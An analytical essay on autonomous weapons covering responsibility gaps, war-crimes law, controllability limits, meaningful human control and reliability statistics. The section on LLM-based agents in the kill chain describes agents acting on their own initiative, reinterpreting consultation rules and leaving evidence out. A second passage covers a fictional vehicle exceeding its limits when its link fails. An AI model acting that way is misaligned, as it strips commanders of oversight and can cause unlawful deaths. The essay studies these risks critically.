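Matthias's argument is weakest where he infers a lack of control from unpredictability. He dismisses statistical knowledge because it can't rule out errors. Yet people are often responsible for harm when all they knew was the statistical risk. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know whether he will hit a child, or which one, but he is responsible if he does. Matthias admits in a footnote that the elevator's maker might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings.

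Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument is:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
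2. The candidates are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. None of them can justly bear it.
4. Therefore an army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that killing people when nobody answers for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

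He rules out the candidates one at a time. Programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on the responsibility by using it anyway. And if the weapon learns, it will make choices its programmers could not predict or control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

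The commander is a more plausible candidate. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will go astray and answers for them. Sparrow thinks the comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold him responsible.

The last candidate is the machine itself. We could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, which would mean making it suffer in a way that we would regret if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like this would be a person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk of death. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own but are not fully responsible for what they do. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the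 people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Much depends on what "chooses" means. Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that these weapons do not decide anything, but apply targeting rules that people gave them, so a person has decided to kill. This is true of a drone that compares sensor readings with a profile, and Sparrow himself treated the autonomous weapons of 2007 as similar to other long-range weapons. The drone in the truck error is a harder case because it learned a rule that nobody gave it. But it has no aims of its own and is still much more like a stray shell than a child soldier.

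Others reply that responsibility is shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command for an answer to Sparrow. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, describes a "chain of responsibility" that assigns duties in advance. Manufacturers would answer for defects and poor safeguards, commanders for deploying a weapon without proper human control, and the state for failing to regulate or review it. This approach works well for the pipe error, where the official failed in her duty. But in the truck error everyone did what the chain required, so no one is to blame.

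### Whether a court could convict anyone

Even when someone is to blame, a court may have to acquit. McDougall (2019) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* that under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty of directly committing a war crime only if they acted with intent and knowledge. The court has interpreted knowledge of a consequence as being virtually certain that it will occur. Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough, although the earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda recognised it.

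The official in the pipe error knew of 3 mistakes in 200 trials. That rate is far below virtual certainty, so the person most to blame for the farmer's death would very probably not be convicted in The Hague. A national court might still convict her of negligence, depending on the country's law.

McDougall considers a conviction more likely if an operator deliberately enters unlawful targeting parameters, if an army sends a weapon that it knows cannot recognise civilians into a crowded area, or if an officer keeps using a weapon after an error has come to light. Heller thinks that "many hands", the large number of people involved, can make it easier to find someone accountable. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about this weakness, but the programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could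 convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This is harder than he suggests, because aiding normally requires that someone else has committed a crime, and the officer is innocent. A prosecutor might have to argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through the officer.

Heller accepts that nobody would be criminally responsible for the truck error, but replies that the same is true of some mistakes by human soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if he was grossly careless. Neither does a bombardier whose bombs are blown into a village by the wind. The lack of criminal responsibility is therefore an objection to autonomous weapons only if they make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

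This reply is strong on criminal guilt, but criminal guilt is only one part of accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability is roughly what Heller discusses. Moral and public accountability concern people's ability to explain their conduct to one another and to public bodies, respectively. Active responsibility is the sense of duty that leads people to prevent harm. The soldier who hit the ambulance can say what he saw and why he fired, and his army can retrain or discipline him. In the truck error, the major can explain why he sent the drone, but perhaps nobody can explain why it picked the farmer.

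Command responsibility makes commanders answer for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but only when the crimes were committed by forces under their effective control. A drone cannot commit a crime, so this rule applies to the major only through the people under him. If the sergeant had launched the drone to kill farmers, the major could be guilty of failing to stop her. If neither she nor anyone else under him committed a crime, Heller agrees that a court has no ground to convict him under this rule.

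Heller considers other gaps in command responsibility very rare, because prosecutors do not have to name the culprit. In the case of Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges required only proof that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control. But the appeal judges overturned Orić's convictions in 2008, partly because the trial judges had not properly established the guilt of any subordinate. Prosecutors also have to prove what the commander knew. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the tribunal's appeal judgment in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, which held that a superior must have had information that put him on notice of offences, and that knowing of some risk was not enough. The Rome Statute sets a broader test for military commanders, but a fast autonomous weapon may give no warning before it kills for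 the first time. After that death the people in charge have notice, so they will find it much harder to plead ignorance if they keep using the drone unchanged and it kills a second farmer in the same way.

### Responsibility for taking the risk

Leveringhaus gives the best answer to the truck error in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry* (2022). He argues that people who launch an autonomous weapon know it may behave in unforeseen ways, so they are responsible for exposing others to that risk. Nobody could have foreseen that the drone would learn to associate white pickups with mortars, but it was foreseeable that a weapon that keeps learning in a district full of civilians might learn something wrong.

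Leveringhaus adds that the risk may be reasonable or reckless. If the army could have frozen the software with little disadvantage, letting it learn was reckless, and the people who allowed it are to blame. If learning made the drone much safer for civilians overall, and the mortars were killing people every hour, the risk may have been justified, in which case nobody acted wrongly even though the farmer was killed.

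So the reply narrows the responsibility gap without closing it. The remaining deaths result from justified risks, and we already accept some deaths of this kind, such as when a well-maintained ambulance on an emergency call loses a tyre and hits a pedestrian. Sparrow would probably answer that weapons are different because their purpose is to kill. That is a good reason to owe the victim's family an explanation and compensation, but not to blame someone when nobody did wrong.

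Militaries sometimes hold people responsible without asking whether they had control. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, cites the US Navy, which makes a captain responsible for her ship even while she sleeps. If the ship collides with another through the crew's negligence, the Navy relieves her of command. Filler thinks the same rule should apply to officers who use artificial intelligence, and that any accountability gap results from an institution's choice or negligence. But the captain loses only her command, and that penalty is easier to justify without personal fault than a prison sentence.

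In a related proposal, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that someone could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This answers Sparrow's worry that holding the officer responsible would be unfair, since the officer has agreed to it.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a similar idea, the "moral gambit", in 2022. The people who design or deploy the weapon hope that it will work as intended, know that it may not, and accept moral responsibility even for unintended outcomes. Taddeo and Blanchard want others to attribute this responsibility fairly, and the person to accept it as a judgement on his or her own character. They conclude that the gambit is permissible with non-lethal autonomous weapons but not with lethal ones.

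It makes sense to treat destroying equipment differently from killing people. If a drone wrongly disables a farmer's truck, the person who took the risk can apologise and replace it. If it kills the farmer, he has lost his life to a risk he never agreed to, and no one can make up for that by accepting blame. This distinction does not depend on whether the weapon is used in attack or defence. The ship's gun would be permitted to fire at a missile but not at a plane with a pilot.

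### Remedies that need no guilty individual

If it is often hopeless to find a guilty person, the law could hold the state responsible instead. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed this in 2016 under the name "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer pays damages rather than going to prison. Crootof observed that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She argued that these weapons create a need for rules that hold states liable for serious violations of the law of war, just as factories and railways led courts to develop modern tort law.

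McDougall notes that a state can be responsible for the acts of its armed forces without proof of intent. A violation must still be proved, and if the army in the truck error took every feasible precaution, lawyers could disagree about whether it committed one. A tort rule would help the farmer's family most if it made the state pay regardless of fault.

Victims' families also need a way to claim compensation. Foreign states are usually immune from suit in another country's courts, so payment often depends on the goodwill of the government that did the killing. Leveringhaus mentions that the United States compensated victims of Robert Bales, a soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The case shows that a state can pay for a killing it never ordered, but not that states will pay when they prefer to keep an attack secret.

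Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (2023), wants to fill the accountability gap with what she calls imputed accountability. She describes three other kinds of accountability that can fail. Agent accountability is a person's duty to explain their own acts. Forensic accountability is the duty to justify one's conduct to a competent authority, and it includes the legal review of new weapons, which many states carry out poorly or not at all. Political accountability is the duty of governments to make the rules and institutions that the other two require.

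To impute a killing to a person or organisation is to hold them liable for it, whether or not they committed it. In the truck error, a rule might impute the farmer's death to the ministry that fielded the drone. Reed leaves open who would make such findings and admits that a credible international mechanism would be hard to achieve. Imputing the death to the ministry is fair, but imputing criminal guilt to an officer who could not have prevented it would bring back the injustice that Sparrow described.

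Malik and colleagues propose that a government that authorises an autonomous cyber weapon should have to notify a committee of its legislature within 72 hours. The notice would confirm that an internal review had established who was responsible for the deployment and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also state the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session, because false testimony is harder to keep up under questioning than in a written summary. The committee would later publish a redacted finding.

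The duty would cover only offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. Malik and colleagues exclude purely defensive tools to avoid discouraging states from defending themselves. The proposal is therefore a form of graded accountability, though for cyber weapons rather than drones.

They also examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee can consider an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is over, and Australia's may not review particular operations at all. The exception is the pair of intelligence committees in the US Congress, which would see only operations run under intelligence law, not those run by the military. The count rests on the researchers' reading of the statutes. They checked it by running the same laws through three copies of a language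 model and again got one body out of six, but they say this does not replace a second human reader.

In the farming district case, the proposal would have given people outside the government a document. A committee could later have asked why the drone was flying over fields at dusk. But a notice due within 72 hours may arrive after the attack, and it would describe the deployment as a whole rather than any single strike.

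| Remedy | Explanation | Blame | Punishment | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting responsibility in advance | Of the decision to use the weapon | Yes, by consent | Not without a guilty mind | No |
| War torts | If a court or commission hears the claim | Of the state only | No | Yes |
| Imputed accountability | From whoever has to answer | Yes, perhaps unfairly | Possible, perhaps unfairly | Possible |
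| Notifying legislatures | To legislators, and partly to the public | Political only | No | No |

### Whether offensive use makes the gap wider

In a planned attack, people choose the target area, read patrol reports, set the time and sign the order, and staff officers record most of these decisions. When a ship's crew switches its gun to automatic, they make one decision that covers every shot until they turn automatic mode off. If the gun then fires at the wrong aircraft, investigators have to look mainly at decisions that engineers and officials made long before.

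This suggests that offensive use narrows the gap, at least for explanation and proof. A prosecutor can start with the patrol reports on the major's desk to show what he knew. Filler points out that a record of what a system did is evidence, not accountability in itself, because a person still has to answer for it, but without the record it's much harder to know whom to ask.

Other features of an attack widen the accountability gap. The weapon flies over places its owners do not control, so it is more likely to meet something nobody anticipated. Malik and colleagues point out that the time between authorisation and attack lets a commander disclaim knowledge of what the system did. The wreckage lies in enemy territory, where the army's investigators cannot easily go. The attacking government holds the records and can keep them from the victims' side.

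The effect therefore depends on the attack. If an army sends a drone against a radar station at a known location, it will have a thick file and can expect few surprises. If it sends the drone to search a farming district for mortar crews, it may have just as thick a file on the district, but the file will have no information about a farmer the drone might kill by mistake.

Differences in planning time give some support to graded accountability. A staff with hours to plan an attack can record why it chose the place and time, which civilians it expected there and what it knew about the weapon's errors. A gun crew with seconds to respond cannot, so it is reasonable to demand a fuller explanation from the staff. The case for compensation is the same in attack and defence. If an interceptor shoots down an airliner by mistake, the passengers' families have lost as much as the family of a farmer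 wrongly killed in an attack.

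## Controllability: the limits people set on a weapon before and after launch

Enemy jamming cut the radio link to the sergeant's drone soon after she launched it. From then on, only limits people had already set could restrain it. Armies can set several kinds of limits, and the Red Cross wants a treaty to require some of them.

### What each limit prevents, and how it fails

The most basic limit is the list of things a weapon may attack. The Harpy, for example, homes in only on certain radars. But weapons recognise listed targets by appearance or signal, which can mislead. In Ukraine, both armies use tanks of the same Soviet designs. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, proposes a much stricter list that excludes people altogether. The organisation is concerned about attacks in which planners leave the time and place of each strike to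 sensors and software. A weapon barred from targeting people could still kill the crew of a tank, and Article 36 says that such a ban would not be enough.

A permitted area, or geofence, keeps a weapon from straying into the next town or across a border. The weapon has to determine its position to stay inside the area, usually by satellite navigation. An enemy can jam those signals or broadcast false ones. A geofence also doesn't stop civilians from entering the area.

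Limits on duration keep a weapon from acting on old information. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Because timers sometimes fail, the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have a backup that deactivates them if they don't destroy themselves. The protocol allows up to 10% of these mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.

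A cap on the number of engagements limits how many times a weapon can repeat an error. A gun with hundreds of rounds can make the same error several times, but a drone that explodes on impact has an effective cap of one engagement. If an army launches fifty of these drones, however, the cap applies to each drone and not to the whole attack, and all fifty may make the same error because they run the same software.

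Engineers can also program a weapon to abort under certain conditions, for example if a person appears close to the target or the camera image becomes too unclear. But the same sensors and software that picked the target also have to detect the reason to abort. When the drone's software classified the farmer's pipe as a mortar barrel, it registered no civilian to avoid. A human operator might notice the error, but would need a working radio link and enough time to abort before impact.

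The last limit governs what the weapon does when it loses its link to its operator. It can fly home, circle while it tries to reconnect, crash in an empty field, or continue. An enemy can defeat a weapon that flies home by jamming the link, but if the weapon continues and attacks, no one can stop it. One compromise is to let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, but not pick a new one.

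In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) treat an unreliable link as a serious weakness. They score human control over cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria: whether the state understands the weapon, can predict its actions, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. An abort command gets 0.5 for override if the link it depends on may be down. The total is a weighted average in which override counts for 30%. They chose the weights themselves and call them illustrative.

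An average like this can hide a dangerously low score on one point. In one example from Nayak and colleagues, the pass mark is 0.875, and a weapon must also score at least 0.93 on override. A weapon with 0.6 on override and perfect scores on the other four points still gets 0.88 overall, which is above the pass mark. Nayak and colleagues therefore say that assessors also have to check each point separately.

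Some limits can partly replace others. Nobody needs to recall a shell that lands thirty seconds after firing, because little changes on the ground in that time compared with an hour.

### An hour over a valley

Suppose an officer watches live video of a square of countryside, five kilometres on each side, and sees enemy rocket trucks but no civilians. She launches a munition that searches the square for trucks for up to an hour. Civilians could enter the square during that time, before the munition strikes.

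If the square has sides of length *s* and people move at speed *v*, anyone in the square after time *t* must have started within an area of *s*² + 4*svt* + π(*vt*)². This is the square plus a margin as wide as the distance people can cover in that time. The area is an upper limit because people may not be able to travel in a straight line.

| Time since the officer looked | Area to check for people on foot (5 km/h) | Area to check for people in vehicles (40 km/h) |
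|---|---|---|
| None | 25 km² | 25 km² |
| 10 minutes | 44 km² | 298 km² |
| 1 hour | 204 km² | about 5,850 km² |

Most people in the larger areas will stay away, but the officer cannot rule them out based on what she saw at two o'clock. If fighting breaks out in the next valley, families may flee in the same kind of truck that the munition searches for. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that commanders are less able to predict outcomes when a weapon operates over a wider area and for longer, especially if the weapon is unpredictable or the surroundings are complex.

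The ship's gun also fires without approval in automatic mode, and an airliner can approach it much faster than a truck can enter the valley. But the crew stay with the gun, and their radar keeps showing them what is nearby, so their information is seconds old. They can turn off automatic mode when the attack ends, and an enemy cannot jam their switch because a cable connects it to the gun.

People have less control over a weapon as the information they acted on gets older, and distance matters mainly because it makes that information harder to update. A munition with a reliable video link and an attentive operator may be under better control than a ship's gun that the crew leave in automatic mode all night.

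### Responding to reasons, and tracing conduct to a person

Limits are practical tools and do not explain what makes control good enough for someone to bear responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, took an answer from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a potent drug may fail the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions that they consider necessary.

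They call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, including in situations that differ from the actual one. Their example of a system that fails this condition is an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because it responded to the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf.

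The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may justly blame them for its effects. This person need not act at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of the crash, but is still responsible for having started to drink.

The ship's gun does well on tracking if the sea around it is empty. Its crew want to stop whatever is about to hit the ship and spare everything else. The gun responds to speed and course, which in open water are closely connected with whether an object is about to hit the ship. In a crowded strait the connection is weaker. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes. A navy can similarly warn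 ships and aircraft to stay away. Tracing is satisfied if the captain knows when the gun goes wrong and accepts that she will answer for turning on automatic mode.

The drone that killed the farmer clearly fails on tracking. The major wanted to kill mortar crews and spare farmers, but the software responded to a long, thin object, so it would have selected both a mortar crewman and a farmer with a pipe. In the version where the software learned to associate white pickups with mortars, it made the same kind of error as the classifier that relied on snow.

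Tracing is harder to assess. The official who approved the drone knew its weakness, while the major accepted responsibility for the attack but overrated the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost this case. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but misjudge the weapon, so nobody satisfies the condition and there is a responsibility gap. Yet their definition requires only that someone be *in a position* to understand both the weapon's limits and the responsibility for its use, and the official was. The drone therefore passes under the definition, but it may fail under their example, depending on whether she regarded its use as her concern. The definition is the better guide, since an official should not be able to create a gap by taking a narrow view of her job.

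Commanders may also find it hard to meet the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. This includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, how easily an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage this just because a procedure requires it.

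A criminal can meet both conditions. If a commander uses a weapon because she knows it cannot spare civilians, the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and its conduct traces back to her. So meaningful human control makes it possible to blame someone for an attack, but does not make the attack permissible.

### Judgement over each attack, or control throughout the process

Roff and Moyes wrote their paper as a briefing for the diplomats at the 2016 Geneva talks. Their first premise is that it is widely considered unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Their second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer signals to, without understanding why, does not really have control.

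They conclude that a person at the tactical level, close to the fighting, has to judge each attack. Orders from a higher headquarters do not meet this requirement. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, whose rules on precautions address those who "plan or decide upon an attack". On their reading, a weapon may not go on from one attack to another without a new human order.

It is unclear, though, what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes accept that an attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that the law does not settle how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last. If a munition-carrying drone destroys five radars in a valley in an hour, a lawyer could call this one attack or five. Roff and Moyes worry that armies with autonomous weapons will stretch the term until a single order covers a whole campaign. They want the requirement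 of human control to prevent this, but do not say where one attack ends. A reasonable answer is that it ends when the commander's information is too old to support her judgement.

Merel Ekelhof argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that nobody can determine what relationship between people and machines is required without first studying how armies choose and attack targets. Her case study in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) follows an F-16 pilot assigned to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. These bombs steer towards coordinates, so the pilot may never see the compound. Other people normally select the target, check that it is lawful and estimate the civilian harm. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe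 the human role.

Her case shows that no one should expect the person who releases the weapon to make every judgement, because many ordinary air strikes would fail that standard. But it gives less support to a weapon that searches for its target. The F-16's planners examined one particular compound, whereas nobody who plans a search examines the truck that the munition eventually hits, however many planners share the work.

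Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make the related criticism that the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, is too permissive. Their view that different weapons and uses need different degrees of control is also an objection to Roff and Moyes. Requiring a new order for every incoming missile would make the ship's gun useless, unless the whole salvo counts as one attack.

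Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think a person always has to approve an attack shortly before it happens, but they don't trust targeting procedures alone either, because a commander can follow the procedure exactly and still misunderstand the weapon. Elke Schwarz, more pessimistic, argues in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog that people may be unable to exercise meaningful control at all, because of the limits of human cognition, the way algorithms reach their results and the short time available.

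### The proposal for meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual standard requires too much control. They take control to mean direct supervision by a person who can intervene. They object that this supervision needs a steady radio link, which an enemy will attack, and loses the speed that armies want from autonomy.

One proposal, "meaningful human command", adapts mission command, which Western armies already use with human subordinates. In mission command, a commander states the purpose of a mission, the result she wants and the risks she accepts, and leaves the method to the subordinate. Under the proposal, she would do the same with a machine, within limits that engineers have tested beforehand. She would remain accountable for the mission without watching every step.

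Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment ahead of speed and to consult her about any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour at once. She learns of this partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard the episode as a success because the vehicle did what a good subordinate would have done.

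It is sensible to let an ambulance exceed its limits when it cannot reach its commander, because waiting could kill the patient. Giving an armed drone the same permission would be dangerous, because its limits would be weakest when nobody can check it, and an enemy could deliberately create that situation by jamming the link. A commander could instead order that an armed drone's limits stay fixed, or become stricter, when the link is down. This would still be command by intent, but it would give up some of the initiative that makes the model attractive.

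The comparison with a subordinate is also imperfect. Hepworth and colleagues admit that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines, and that it may be impossible to predict what a machine will do in every circumstance. An army lets a lieutenant depart from an order partly because he understands why his commander gave it and will have to defend his choice afterwards. In reply to worries about accountability, Hepworth and colleagues point out that a chain of human decisions always precedes deployment, but this satisfies the tracing condition only if somebody in the chain understood the machine.

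### AI agents that select the evidence

People can also lose control before anyone launches a weapon. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines software that combines reports from drones, radars and intercepted messages into one picture for a commander. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic is concerned with AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent breaks an instruction into steps, uses other programs or sensors to carry them out, checks the results and tries again if necessary.

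It is not known how far armies have got with this. Davidovic's main example of existing software is Lattice, a system made by the American company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors, but she found no public evidence that it relies on such agents. However, she cites a US defence strategy of January 2026 that calls for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

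In one of her examples, a commander says a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent compares images from several cameras, detects a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and reports the most likely truck. Older software would have needed a programmer to anticipate the question.

Davidovic argues that the features that make agents useful here also take judgement away from people. The agent can act on its own initiative, such as by directing another sensor to a truck without asking anyone. It interprets its instructions, including any rule about when it must consult a person. It divides the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes. It also stores earlier observations, which affect how it treats new ones, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer.

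Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why an attack happened. A commander's approval of the strike may not be enough to meet it. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor approved the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

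The analogy shows that approval at the end is a weak safeguard, but it proves less about agents than she suggests. Commanders have always depended on analysts who decide which reports to pass on, and the police officer in her example is human. Investigators can question an analyst about a missing report and discipline him for leaving it out, but with an agent they can at best examine its records, and Davidovic expects these systems to be more opaque than earlier ones. Her argument is therefore strongest when applied to accountability. Tests would be needed to show whether agents omit important evidence more often than analysts do, and she reports none.

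Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. She recommends that governments stop treating human judgement as their main safeguard where it has little effect, test the agents more thoroughly, and decide how far removed from the outcome human judgement may be. She also wants some rules that don't depend on a language model to interpret them. For example, ordinary code could block any strike inside a marked village, although it would not show which reports the agent had left out.

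She expects that armies will need other AI systems to monitor the agents, because people cannot follow so much data in real time. An officer who supervises the monitoring system would be judging whether the software performs as expected, which requires different training from judging whether the truck is a lawful target.

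## Reliability: how often the weapon errs, and how that can be known

A weapon with a short target list and a small permitted area may still attack the wrong thing. Reliability concerns how often that happens. It differs from predictability, which is how well people can tell beforehand what the weapon will do in a particular case. The drone that killed the farmer had been right in 98.5% of its desert trials, but nobody could have predicted which pipe it would misidentify. A weapon can also be unreliable but predictable. If testers find that it always mistakes a certain make of tractor for a missile launcher, commanders can avoid using it near farms.

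Working as designed does not by itself make a weapon lawful. A land mine that explodes under every footstep works as designed, whether a soldier or a civilian steps on it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, requires a legal review in addition to tests.

Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that even a rifle has no single reliability figure, because it jams less often in a laboratory than in the field, and less often in a temperate forest than in a sandy desert. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the surroundings also determine what it can mistake for a target.

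### How the mix of objects changes the result

Suppose that a weapon's software detects 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 2% of all other objects as hostile. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the weapon attacks everything the software flags. If *h* is the share of objects that are hostile, the share of attacks that hit a hostile object is 0.95*h* / (0.95*h* + 0.02(1 − *h*)). For 10,000 objects, this gives:

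| Share of objects that are hostile | Hostile objects attacked | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,025 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 97.9% |
| 2% | 190 | 196 | 49.2% |

The software is the same in every row. It hardly ever causes a wrongful attack where almost everything in view is hostile. But where only 2% is hostile, most of its attacks are wrongful, because the 2% of harmless objects it mistakes for hostile ones outnumber the 95% of hostile objects it identifies correctly. To make 99% of attacks correct in the last row, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000 harmless objects.

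Defensive weapons can also work in the conditions of the bottom row, as the American Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003 did. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missiles heading for areas the batteries defended, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the invented software above had seen each of those flights once, it would have attacked about 820 of them.

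Patriot did much better than that. It engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so two errors amount to a false alarm rate of around one in a million or less. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven. Patriot was used defensively, and targets made up a far smaller share of the objects it encountered than they do for most attacking weapons. That share may be much higher for a drone that hunts tanks near a front line from which civilians have fled.

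People can raise the proportion of real threats among the objects a weapon encounters without changing its software. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which keep friendly planes out of the places where a battery expects missiles. A ship's crew achieves a similar effect by switching its gun to automatic only after an attack has begun.

### What a clean test record can show

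The calculation above treats the error rates as known, but testers have to estimate them from a limited number of trials. The estimate is weakest when the weapon has never failed.

If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

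| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row is a real case. According to *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, by the American watchdog group POGO, a missile-defence system intercepted all twelve of its targets in tests between 2007 and 2015, and Lockheed Martin advertised a "100% success rate". Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate above one in five. The evidence is slightly weaker still, because the twelve targets flew in only ten tests, and targets in the same test share the same weather and crew.

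The second row applies to the farmer's death. In one version of that case, testers tried the drone on farms and saw no errors. If they ran 200 trials, the true error rate could still have been 1.5%, the rate testers found in the desert in the other version.

Thirty thousand trials would take almost two years at fifty a day, and a single failure would raise the number required to about 47,000. Armies can run that many trials only in simulation or on stored images. The Pentagon's directive encourages testers to use simulation when checking whether a change to a weapon has damaged its safety features. But a simulated village contains only the objects its designers thought to include, such as pipes and pickup trucks, so the trials don't test the weapon on anything they left out.

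### New places, deception and updates

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the weapon will meet the same kinds of situation in war as in testing. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, examined what happens if it does not. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images of the ground at night and through cloud. For over 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks score about 99%.

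Shaya blanked out the centre of each image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these images still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could recognise vehicles from the ground around them, which is the same fault as in the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

Shaya used a newer collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle, to measure how much this fault lowers accuracy. He trained a network on scenes of sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on images from those scenes that he had held back from training, but 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When he showed it only the vehicle, without the new background, it scored 30.8%. A second network, which its makers had trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better in the new scenes.

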